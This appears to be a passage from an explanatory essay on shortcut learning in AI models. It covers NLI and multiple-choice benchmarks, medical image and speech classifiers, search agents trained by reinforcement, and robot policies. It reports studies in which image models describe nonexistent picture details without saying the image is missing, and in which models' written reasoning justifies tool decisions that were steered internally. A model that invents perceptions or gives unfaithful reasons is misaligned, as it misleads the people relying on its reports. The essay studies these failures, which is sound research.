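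Later results don't fully support the title of their paper. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by replacing each premise with one from a random other pair. The two sentences are then unrelated, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer to "neutral". Models trained on MNLI did so in only 47% to 82% of cases. SQuAD2.0, a set of questions about short passages, also contains strong cues in the questions alone. But when Elazar and colleagues swapped the passages, models trained on both parts changed their answers at least 97% of the time, so they relied little on those cues, unlike the MNLI models.

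A model's reliance on the premise could also change without affecting its ordinary score. Adding pairs with swapped premises to the training data raised how often one MNLI model changed its answer from 71.5% to 99.7%, while its accuracy stayed at 89.3%. GPT-3 changed its answer 93% of the time with no worked examples in the prompt, but only 62% of the time with three examples of each label, even though its accuracy improved.

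Passing this test does not show understanding either. Elazar and colleagues point out that a model using word overlap would do well, because a random premise shares few words with the hypothesis. A partial-input test also cannot detect overlap, because measuring it requires both sentences. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) gives other examples of simple patterns that appear only in the full input, so a dataset on which the partial-input model fails may still contain an easy shortcut.

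### Multiple-choice questions without the question

Newer language models can do well when shown only part of each test question, even without training on the dataset. *Artifacts or Abduction?* (2024) gave several models only the answer options of multiple-choice questions, with a few worked examples. In 11 of 12 cases, they scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the most common answer. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) repeated this with 12 stronger models on school science, college subjects and graduate-level questions. All scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% of the school science questions right from the options alone, where guessing would score about 25%.

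To find out how, they had the models write out their reasoning and classified 180 of these texts. Some models used shallow cues. One chose 1.5 from a list of numbers because it was the "messiest". More often, the models ruled out false statements, recalled relevant facts, or inferred the missing question and answered it. For school science, the inferred question matched the meaning of the real one 83% of the time when the model answered correctly, but only 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly.

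A model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer, so the researchers checked whether it did. They altered the options of 42 questions, for instance by duplicating the correct option or replacing one with "banana", and the three models they studied always either mentioned the change or switched answers. The researchers still treat the reasoning only as "soft evidence".

The researchers confirmed one cue by changing an answer option. The question, which was hidden from the model, asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, and the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the correct answer, the engine, as the only item not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle as the odd one out.

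Picking the odd one out is a lower explanation than knowing chemistry, but reconstructing a missing question from its answers is not, because it requires both the knowledge the question was testing and the ability to infer the question. A high score on partial input can therefore be evidence of more ability instead of less, and the score alone does not show which. *BenchMarker* (2026) similarly found that models were much more accurate on questions they could answer from the options alone, but slightly less accurate on those it classed as having shortcuts. Removing the options is one way to avoid the problem. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) recommends having models answer in their own words and using another model to compare each answer with a reference, which changed the rankings of several models.

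### Image questions without the image

The same test works for models that take both pictures and text. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of late 2025 the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal scores. They rarely said that anything was missing, and often described details of a picture that did not exist. So even if a model describes an image in its reasoning, that is poor evidence that it used the image.

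These percentages include lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level questions with four options, GPT-5.1 scored 76.0% with images and 47.9% without them, so it kept 63% of its score. Guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.1 scored 51 points above that with images and 23 points above it without them, so it kept 45% of its gain over guessing.

Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. The table gives GPT-5.1's results in percent.

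| Benchmark | Guessing | All questions, no images | All questions, with images | Questions left | Questions left, with images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (college subjects) | 25 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 428 of 1,730 | 67.1 |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 20 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 514 of 2,000 | 41.1 |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 20 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 240 of 1,042 | 15.4 |

GPT-5.1 had a high residual performance on MMMU-Pro, so it must have used the images for many of these questions. It had no residual performance on MicroVQA, though the questions left there may be the hardest for other reasons. Images also raised its score on the full MicroVQA set by 18 points, so it cannot have ignored them altogether. Still, answering from the text explains far more of its success on MicroVQA, which covers microscopy, than on MMMU-Pro, which covers college subjects.

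The team also took a small language model that cannot process images and fine-tuned it on a large set of questions about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The wording of the questions must therefore contain very strong cues. But the image models scored lower than this text-only model, so they evidently did not make full use of the cues available to them.

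A model that answers a question from the text alone may be using patterns in the benchmark or ordinary knowledge. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) separates the two by training a text-only model on part of a benchmark's questions and testing it on the rest. On VSI-Bench, which generates its questions from templates, training raised the model's score by 17.9 points, so the questions contained patterns it could learn. On MMMU, the predecessor of MMMU-Pro, training helped little, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions without images. GPT-4o probably relied mostly on what it already knew about the subjects.

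*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) explains why training doesn't correct this. If the question nearly determines the answer, a model that ignores the image has almost as low a training loss as one that uses it. In terms of the coloured-digits example, learning to use the image would save too few bits on the labels. The paper found that images added 1 to 77 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the domain.

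The newest models still answer many image-based questions correctly without the images. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models averaged 35.5% on 1,116 science questions with images and 21.0% without them, and only 9.2% of the replies in the second case mentioned that an image was missing. In *HumanVQA* (2026), GPT-6 Luna's score fell from 88.4% to 54.3% when the images were removed. Benchmark designers can prevent most of this. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 visual tasks with the pictures and videos removed. The model passed 67 tasks at least once, mostly questions with two possible answers that it could guess by luck, but it passed only 4 all three times.

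Testing whether a model uses what the text suggests requires images that contradict it, like the rewritten captions of Srikanth and Rudinger. *Believing Is Seeing* (2026) recorded what GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon answered from the text alone, then showed them unusual pictures. In one part of the experiment, each model gave the answer the text suggested, despite the picture, on only two to four items, too few for a planned follow-up test. Models that can answer many questions without the picture may still follow it when it disagrees with the text.

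## Medical classifiers that pick up the recording conditions

A model that answers a question about a picture it has not received must be using the text. It is harder to tell which part of the input a model uses when it receives only a picture or a sound recording. An X-ray carries traces of the machine, the hospital and how staff positioned the patient, and a sound recording carries traces of the microphone and the room. If most of the sick patients come from one place and most of the healthy ones from another, any of these traces can indicate the diagnosis. Delzer and Bender mention cancer classifiers that relied on how a particular laboratory stained its tissue samples. In several other cases, researchers have found good evidence that a classifier does not depend on the disease, but have not found a single cue that explains its answers.

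### Pneumonia and the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional neural networks on chest X-rays and tested them at hospitals that had supplied no training data. Their 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The labels marked 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays as pneumonia, but only 1.2% of those from the NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays were of patients too ill to leave the ward, and the labelling software there also counted cases where a radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

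The scores are again AUROC × 100, with each pair made up of one X-ray with pneumonia and one without.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on a mixture of both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 75.0 | 69.5 | 77.3 | 72.5 |
| Mount Sinai | 71.7 | 80.2 | 86.2 | 75.6 |
| Both | 73.3 | 80.5 | 93.1 | 81.5 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 93.1 on the mixture, but only 73.3 and 80.5 on the hospitals separately. Most pairs in the mixture combine a pneumonia X-ray from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free one from the NIH, so a network can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, without using the images, scores 86.1. Within a single hospital, the same rule scores 50.

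The network's scores within each hospital and in Indiana are therefore a better guide to how well it performs without the hospital cue. It scored highest of the three networks in Indiana, but only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, so the margin of error is about seven points either way. Recognising the hospital explains the network's high score on the mixture, but not why it beat chance on the other tests.

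Other recording conditions could explain part of the rest. Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department used machines from different manufacturers, and a network trained to tell their X-rays apart made no mistakes. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. But few of these X-rays came from the emergency department, so ranking them by department alone would score only about 51.

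Zech and colleagues tested whether the unequal pneumonia rates had caused the problem by assembling five groups of patients, each with 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from the NIH. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Score on the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
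|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 89.9 | 64.1 |
| 9% | 1% | 86.0 | 65.0 |
| 5% | 5% | 73.9 | 73.2 |
| 1% | 9% | 80.7 | 70.3 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 84.9 | 68.3 |

When the hospital did not predict the disease, the networks did equally well on data from where they were trained and on data from Indiana. The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the higher they scored on the former and the lower they scored on the latter. This is strong evidence that the networks used the hospital as a cue.

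It is harder to say how the networks recognised the hospital. A network trained to identify the hospital was correct for 99.95% of the NIH X-rays and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One useful feature was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, but the token was not necessary. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH pictures into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions each identified the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Each region in such a network also carries some information from its surroundings, so the regions are not fully independent, but the signal was clearly not confined to one corner.

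### COVID-19 from two collections

Early in the pandemic, several research teams trained COVID-19 detectors on positive X-rays from one source and negative X-rays from another, so a detector could label every X-ray correctly by recognising its source. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built detectors in the same way, using 408 positive X-rays that other researchers had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and negative X-rays from the NIH. When they tested the networks on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain, predictive performance fell by half. Networks trained on the Spanish X-rays also did well on new X-rays from the same collection and badly on the first dataset, even though the positive and negative Spanish X-rays came from the same region.

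A network can score lower at a new hospital without having relied on a spurious cue, because the disease may look different there. X-rays printed in articles, for instance, probably show clearer signs of COVID-19 than X-rays of all patients who test positive. DeGrave and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting Spanish X-rays as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease. The drop in score remained, and it was no smaller for simpler models.

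Attribution maps highlighted the lungs, but also the side markers, arrows, the edges of the picture, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Since such maps can mislead, the team also edited some pictures. Swapping the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray multiplied the network's odds of COVID-19 for the negative one by about a million. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, a control that the source tag experiments lacked, only 4 raised the odds more. Moving the shoulders of a negative X-ray to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive ones, multiplied its odds by about 700. Each of these figures comes from a single example.

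The team also trained another type of network to redraw negative X-rays to look positive, and positive ones to look negative. The network changed the side markers and borders, but it also made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as the presence or absence of the disease would. The detectors reliably assigned the redrawn X-rays to the new class. The differences that a detector could have used therefore included real signs of disease.

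Some spurious cues also work at new hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from the front or the back, in both collections. If men were more likely than women to have COVID-19 in both collections, a network could use sex as a cue in both. They concluded that real signs of COVID-19 accounted for only a minority of their networks' performance. Zech and colleagues describe a similar risk with collapsed lungs, which doctors often treat by inserting a chest tube. A network that detected the tubes could do well at any hospital, but it would miss untreated patients, whom doctors most need to find.

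Networks trained in the same way may also use different cues, as the hundred copies of BERT did. The team examined hundreds of networks for this reason, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

Researchers can search for cues systematically by building a separate detector for each one they suspect. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* did this and found that sharpness and contrast helped separate the positive and negative images in COVIDx, an early public dataset. The same detectors found no cues in three datasets curated by medical professionals, but this method misses any cue for which no one has built a detector.

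### Hiding the lungs

An investigator can remove the signs of disease from an image instead of removing a suspected cue. *Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Haynes and colleagues tested COVID-19 classifiers on X-rays with the lungs covered. Many of the classifiers, especially those with no earlier training on a related task, could still tell the healthy patients from the others. *All I Hear is Noise?* (Jouaiti and Ma, 2026) reports that covering the lungs did not change the performance of some networks pretrained on ImageNet.

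Covering the lungs did not lower those networks' scores, so the networks did not need the signs of disease in the lungs to reach them. But everything else was still in the picture, including the markers, the borders and the shoulders, so the result does not identify what the networks used. They may still have used the lungs when the lungs were visible, even if the rest of the picture was enough to reach the same scores.

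Sourget and colleagues tested networks for five conditions on chest X-rays with the lungs hidden and on X-rays showing only the lungs, using 93,203 images from PadChest, a Spanish collection. For every condition, networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs hidden than with only the lungs visible. For pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and partial collapse of a lung, their scores on the lungs alone were close to chance or below it. Networks trained on images of the lungs alone did well on such images, so the lungs contained useful information. The networks trained on whole images had apparently not learned to use that information by itself, although the unfamiliar black area around the lungs may also have lowered their scores.

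Hiding the lungs does not always hide the disease, because one of the five conditions was an enlarged heart and fluid around the lungs can extend beyond the hidden area. This is a less likely explanation for pneumonia, where networks trained with a whole rectangle around the lungs blacked out still scored 74. Sourget and colleagues also trained a simple model on only the patient's birth year, sex and the direction of the X-rays, without the image. It scored 60 for pneumonia and between 70 and 77 for the other conditions. These three facts could provide much of the signal for some conditions, but they do not fully explain the 74 for pneumonia.

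The same test can support the competence explanation. Doctors diagnose glaucoma, an eye disease, from the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested on pictures of the disc alone scored 78, while those trained and tested on pictures without it scored 58, or 44 when a rectangle also hid the disc's outline. We would expect this pattern if the networks used the signs of glaucoma. But the size of the disc, which is not by itself a sign of the disease, also affected their answers.

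### Diets from knees and diseases from silence

Some tasks have no genuine signs to detect. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes a study in which Hill and colleagues trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The study used more than 25,000 X-rays of 4,789 patients at five sites, and the networks scored 73 for beer and 63 for beans on a scale where guessing scores 50 (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). A knee does not show what its owner eats or drinks, so nobody would accept the competence explanation, whatever the score.

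The researchers suspected that the networks were using differences in equipment and markers between sites. These would help predict who ate beans if people near one site ate them more often than people near another. But when the researchers prevented a network from learning one such cue, it learned another that it had previously ignored, and their attempts to remove the bias had little success. The networks could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. A score of 63 is only slightly better than guessing, so several weak cues together could produce it. Attribution maps did not help to find these cues, since *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes the maps for the bean predictions as spurious.

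Sound recordings allow a simpler test, because a classifier that detects a disease from speech should fail when nobody is speaking. Researchers had already found that a classifier could use the silent parts alone to detect Alzheimer's disease in one collection of recordings with nearly 100% accuracy. Jouaiti and Ma repeated this test on five other datasets. They used a voice detector to cut out the speech and joined the remaining pieces. They trained classifiers on these silences, on the first second of each recording, and on whole recordings, and tested them on new speakers. The table gives F1 scores in percent for one of the three ways they represented the sound, which was based on the pretrained speech model wav2vec 2.0.

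| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | First second | Whole recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria (poor control of the speech muscles) | 75 | 87 | 90 | 71 |
| DAIC-WOZ | Depression | 74 | 74 | 74 | 69 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 54 | 74 | 46 | 54 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 72 | 75 | 65 | 62 |
| UCLASS | Place of recording | 71 | 85 | 89 | 66 |

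In three of the five datasets, silence was at least as useful as the whole recording. Everyone in UCLASS stutters, so Jouaiti and Ma had the classifier predict the recording location instead. It scored 89%, which confirms that silence contains information about the location, but not that a diagnosis would depend on that information.

The evidence for the diseases is weaker than the table suggests. TORGO has only 15 speakers, so the test set had about three. Dysarthria can also affect breathing, which might still be audible after the speech is removed. In DAIC-WOZ, about three quarters of the participants were not depressed, so a classifier that always answered "not depressed" would score about 66%. The first second is a poor test for Neurovoz because it contains speech in 90% of the recordings. In MDVR-KCL, silence was much less useful than speech, as the competence explanation predicts.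 However, with noise reduction and a different description of the sound, classifiers scored 87% on both silence and whole unprocessed recordings.

Jouaiti and Ma looked for the cue in TORGO. Loudness was the most important feature for one of their classifiers, perhaps because the microphone distance varied. But after they adjusted all the recordings to the same loudness, that classifier scored 92% on silence, up from 90%. As with the knees, removing the most obvious cue did not remove the signal. Noise reduction lowered the score on silence in TORGO, which suggests that background noise contributed, but it raised some scores in other datasets. Jouaiti and Ma say that they have not identified the cues and that speech may account for some of the performance.

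### A cue inherited from a pretrained model

A classifier can also inherit a cue from the model it is built on. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match pictures with their captions, and PubMedCLIP is a version trained further on radiology pictures. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used PubMedCLIP to convert X-rays into lists of numbers and trained a COVID-19 classifier on those lists. They took COVID-negative X-rays from the NIH, and both positive and negative ones from the collection of articles and websites that DeGrave and colleagues also used.

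The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. It classified every NIH picture correctly but gave false alarms on 10 of the 25 negative pictures (40%) from the other collection. A rule that reported COVID-19 for every picture in that collection and for none from the NIH would have an average accuracy of about 82%, but would give false alarms on all 25 negative pictures, so the source alone does not explain the classifier's answers.

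To find out what PubMedCLIP had passed on, Kauffmann and colleagues used an existing extension of layer-wise relevance propagation that highlights what makes a model treat two images as similar. In two pairs of COVID-19 X-rays, it was writing on the images. *How overlooked flawed prediction strategies propagate through commonly used machine learning models*, a statement from the researchers' institute, BIFOLD, attributes this reliance on text to CLIP and warns that such widely used models become "a single point of failure" for everything built on them.

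The X-ray evidence consists of attribution maps, but the team tested the reliance on text directly in CLIP. A truck classifier built on CLIP was right on 85.0% of ordinary pictures and 80.5% after the team added a logo to each. When they removed the parts of CLIP that responded most strongly to text, accuracy with logos rose to 85.0%. Classifiers built on two models trained without captions lost at most 0.3 points when the team added logos. But those two models tended to rely on the people in pictures of fish.

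The short explanation "it responds to text" covers part of the behaviour of several classifiers. Someone who examined only the COVID-19 classifier might have listed each kind of annotation as a separate cue.

Other cues are too spread out to point to in this way. Kauffmann and colleagues also studied a program that finds faulty products by comparing photographs of them with photographs of good ones. It relied partly on fine detail across the whole picture, including the background. When they switched to a better way of shrinking the photographs, which smooths out that detail, the program missed 26% of the faulty products instead of 4%.

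### How much a vague explanation predicts

"It uses something about the recording" is a lower explanation than "it detects the disease" and takes almost as few words to state, but it doesn't predict a classifier's answer to any particular X-ray. Someone using it to record a thousand answers would still have to write down all thousand. "It detects the disease" predicts every answer, so only the classifier's errors have to be listed as exceptions. The vague explanation does predict some things about overall scores, such as a drop at a hospital with different equipment, but not how large the drop will be or which patients it will affect.

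Naming the cues makes the explanation more useful but also longer. For the COVID-19 networks, the list would include side markers, arrows, borders and the position of the shoulders, and perhaps the patient's sex and the direction of the X-rays. The explanation would also have to include how much each cue counts and what happens when cues conflict. The word cues in the argument comprehension task raised the same difficulty.

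A short summary can sometimes replace a long list of features. Many parts of an X-ray reveal the hospital, but an observer who can look up the hospital in the records does not need to know which parts. The pneumonia network trained on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and NIH probably orders most pairs in the mixture as the rule "it ranks Mount Sinai X-rays above NIH ones" predicts. This explanation is both lower and short, but it covers only pairs from different hospitals. It predicts nothing about two X-rays from Mount Sinai, where the network still ranks 80.5% of the pairs correctly, or about any X-ray from Indiana. Nobody has found even a partial summary of this kind for the knee X-rays.

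Someone deciding whether to use a classifier may reply that a vague explanation is enough. A doctor who learns that a COVID-19 detector scores the same with the lungs covered has good reason not to trust it, whether it relies on the markers or the shoulders in the image. Hill makes a related point in Dartmouth Health's account: the burden of proof rises steeply when researchers use such models to discover new patterns in medicine. On this view, people who want to use the classifier have to show that it detects the disease, even if their critics have no complete alternative explanation for its scores.

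This is a good reply for the doctor's decision, but repairing a classifier takes more. Kauffmann and colleagues could restore the truck classifier's accuracy because they knew that text was the problem, while Hill and colleagues blocked one cue after another with little success. A reason to withhold trust also doesn't establish that a classifier has no ability. The pneumonia network trained on both hospitals used the hospital as a cue, and it still had the best score of the three in Indiana.

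## Language-model agents that call a tool because of a prompt cue

The knee X-ray study found that its networks relied on something other than diet, but could not identify what it was. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting a cue in the training data. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did so with a language-model agent, which can call tools such as a search engine while it works on a question. The paper set out to explain a single decision, whether to search, in a model that can do many other things.

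### How a model learns when to search

A language model produces only text, so it calls a tool by writing text in an agreed format. *VerlTool* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the training software that Yang and colleagues used. The model writes a query between a pair of search tags. When the closing tag appears, the software runs the search and adds the results to the text, and the model continues from there. The software also runs Python code that the model writes between another pair of tags.

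The model learns when to search by reinforcement, without anyone marking the right moments. It attempts each question several times, and training makes the more successful attempts more probable. Yang and colleagues used eight attempts per question. Another language model, GPT-5 Nano, compared each final answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. If three of the eight attempts succeed, the average reward is 0.375. Training raises the probability of everything the model wrote in the successful attempts, including any search calls, because their reward is 0.625 above the average, and lowers it for the failed attempts, which are 0.375 below. If all eight attempts get the same reward, the model learns nothing from that question.

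Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Search-R1*, had earlier trained models to search with a reward that depended only on the final answer. In the prompt, they told the model that it could search if it found that it lacked some knowledge. The competence explanation of a search call is similarly that the model judged that it needed information. But the reward did not depend on any such judgement, since a correct answer received the same reward with or without a pointless search.

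### A label on the factual questions

Yang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, on 500 factual questions that a search helps to answer and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath. They added a cue to every factual question and to none of the mathematics problems. In separate training runs, the cue was a source label containing "WEB_INDEX_742", the word "REFERENCE" in brackets, or an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. During training, a model that searched whenever the cue appeared would do as well as one that searched whenever it lacked a fact.

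To tell these apart, the researchers tested the models on mathematics problems that did not require a search, giving each problem once with the cue and once without. Some problems came from DeepMath and others from GSM8K, a set of easier school problems not used in training. The table gives the percentage of problems on which the model searched anyway.

| Cue in the test | Cue in training? | DeepMath, with cue | DeepMath, without | GSM8K, with cue | GSM8K, without |
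|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source label | Yes | 22.6 | 2.7 | 40.1 | 0.9 |
| Source label | No | 2.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| "REFERENCE" | Yes | 9.5 | 1.8 | 21.3 | 1.2 |
| "REFERENCE" | No | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Answer tags | Yes | 23.4 | 1.7 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Answer tags | No | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Before any of this training, the model searched on at most 0.4% of the problems. After training, searching on GSM8K rose by 39 percentage points with the source label. Accuracy was 83.0% with the label and 84.4% without it, so the final answers would hardly have revealed the new behaviour.

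### Did the model judge that it needed information?

The two versions of each problem differed only in the cue the researchers planted, so they could compare the two explanations directly. Adding a label does not change what a problem requires, so a model that searched only when it needed information should have searched equally often on both versions. It should also have searched more often on harder problems. The model solved more than 80% of the GSM8K problems and little more than half of the DeepMath ones, yet with two of the three cues it searched about twice as often on GSM8K.

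The competence explanation becomes longer, but has no fewer exceptions, if its defenders add that the label led the model to judge, mistakenly, that it needed information. The label alone already gives the same predictions. The meaning of the cue did matter. When Yang and colleagues put cues that suggested programming on the factual questions, such as the header of a Python notebook cell, searching on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 points. A label that sounds like a web source may make a search seem more appropriate. But the models trained without the cue rarely searched when they saw the same label in the test, so its meaning was not enough without the training.

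The cue explanation has many exceptions of its own. "It searches when it sees the label" is wrong about the 59.9% of labelled GSM8K problems on which the model did not search. "It never searches on mathematics" is wrong less often. The cue explanation does better if it gives probabilities instead of firm predictions. Suppose 1,000 of these decisions are recorded, half of them with the label. Encoding the record takes about 732 bits using only the overall search rate of 20.5%, and about 523 bits using separate rates for labelled and unlabelled problems. The saving grows with the number of decisions and soon exceeds the length of the few extra words needed to mention the label. The cue explanation is therefore both lower and shorter. It explains why the model searches more often when the label is present, but not why it searches on some labelled problems and not others.

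It also leaves out how the model solves the problems. A model that got 83% of the labelled GSM8K problems right had to turn a story into a calculation and carry it out, and a source label doesn't help with either step.

The competence explanation is harder to test when nobody has planted a cue. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) counted a tool as necessary for a model if the model failed at least once in ten attempts without it. By this standard, four models were wrong about whether to call a tool on 26.5% to 54.0% of arithmetic problems and 30.8% to 41.8% of factual questions. On 38.2% of the arithmetic problems, Qwen3-8B called a calculator although it had answered correctly in all ten attempts without one. An unneeded call is therefore not in itself evidence that the model responded to a cue.

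Cheng and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict, from a model's internal states, whether it needed the tool. In most of the wrong decisions they traced, this internal signal was correct but the model's action did not match it. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) likewise predicted the need for a tool before six models began to answer, with AUROC scores of 89 to 96 out of 100. Yet the models called tools far too often. If such a signal counts as a judgement, that judgement often does not determine whether the model calls the tool. Neither team studied models with a planted cue, so it is unknown whether the label changes this signal or leads to a search without changing it.

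The reasons a model gives also cannot reliably show why it called a tool. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could usually predict a model's decision to call a tool before it wrote any reasoning. They then altered the model's internal states to make a call more or less likely. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions in models that reasoned first, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision. In one example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool was a volume control. The unaltered model wrote that it could not play songs, while the altered model wrote that setting the volume to 100 was the correct response.

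### When the cue took hold

Yang and colleagues varied the percentage of training questions with the answer-tag cue that were factual. At 50%, the other half were mathematical, so the cue did not indicate which type a question was. The table shows how many percentage points searching rose when the cue was present in the test.

| Share of cued training questions that were factual | Rise on DeepMath | Rise on GSM8K |
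|---|---|---|
| 100% | 21.7 | 9.5 |
| 90% | 12.1 | 9.0 |
| 80% | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| 70% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 2.1 | 0.7 |

The effect was strong at 80% and above and largely gone at 70% and below. Each row comes from a single training run of only 30 steps, so the exact threshold is uncertain. It may also shift with longer training, just as the switching points in the coloured-digit task shifted with the amount of data.

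Some planted cues had no clear effect. When the researchers put the programming cues on the mathematics problems, the models did not make clearly more unneeded Python calls on factual questions than models trained without the cues. Yang and colleagues suggest that a cue takes hold only if the model is learning to use the tool well. Accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while accuracy on DeepMath stayed between 45% and 50%. Their explanation is plausible, but they compared only one tool that the model learned to use with one that it did not, and the tools differ in other ways.

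Yang and colleagues also removed the habit in further runs by penalising unnecessary tool calls. GPT-5 Nano judged whether each call was necessary, and the model lost 0.5 from its reward for each one that was not. Searching on mathematics fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy was on average slightly higher than in models trained without any cue. These results cover only mathematics, and a model that had stopped searching altogether would have produced the same figures, so they do not show that the model still searched when it needed to.

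### Robots that follow the camera angle

A cue can also determine which task a robot attempts. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) studied vision-language-action models, which control a robot from camera pictures and a written instruction. The researchers trained several models in a simulator on two tasks, each of which involved picking up a bowl from a different place. Each task was always shown from its own camera angle, so a model could identify the task from the picture and ignore the instruction.

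The researchers then crossed the combinations, giving the first task's instruction with the second task's camera angle and vice versa. The *shortcut rate* is the percentage of crossed trials in which the robot attempted the task that went with the camera angle, meaning that the gripper first closed nearer to the wrong bowl position. The table gives average percentages over three training runs.

| Model | Success, familiar combinations | Success, crossed combinations | Shortcut rate |
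|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 70 | 0 | 99 |
| π0.5 | 66 | 0 | 100 |
| MiniVLA | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| SmolVLA | 62 | 10 | 0 |

For the first three models, the camera angle predicts almost every attempt on the crossed trials, with far fewer exceptions than the source label. SmolVLA also failed most of these trials, but never by attempting the other task. It had trained on the same demonstrations but did not use the shortcut, so someone who looked only at its success rate might have blamed the shortcut by mistake. Even for π0, the camera angle explains only which bowl position the robot goes to. The robot still has to grip the bowl and put it in the right place, which it did in 70% of the familiar trials.

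Stronger cues had more effect on a physical robot. When only the colour of a cup was correlated with the task, SmolVLA had a shortcut rate of 0%, and a version built on an older vision-language model had a rate of 17.5%. When a blue towel in the background was also correlated with one of the tasks, SmolVLA's rate rose to 27.5% and the other version's rose to 100%.

Gerigk and colleagues reduced the shortcut by adding a classifier that predicted the task from the picture, and training the visual part of the model to make that prediction harder. In the simulator, π0's shortcut rate fell from 99% to 0%, and its success on crossed trials rose from 0% to 48%. However, one of the three π0.5 runs kept a shortcut rate of about 90%. After this training, a new classifier could still identify the task from the model's visual features, so a model can retain information about a cue it no longer acts on.

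### From planted cues to data that nobody arranged

Clever Hans gave his answers by tapping a hoof. Pfungst could set off the tapping by deliberately moving his own head, but the horse had already acquired the habit. Yang and colleagues created such a habit, which shows that rewarding final answers is enough to produce it under some conditions. Planting a cue also lets researchers check their methods against a known answer. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) used planted cues to test three kinds of explanation method for image models. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know the cue, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

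Experiments with planted cues cannot show how common such habits are in ordinary models. The search and robot experiments each used only two kinds of task, with a cue that nearly always distinguished them. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained to have one trait, and found that this training left stronger traces inside them than more varied training probably would. A method that detects planted habits may therefore miss habits that arise in ordinary training.

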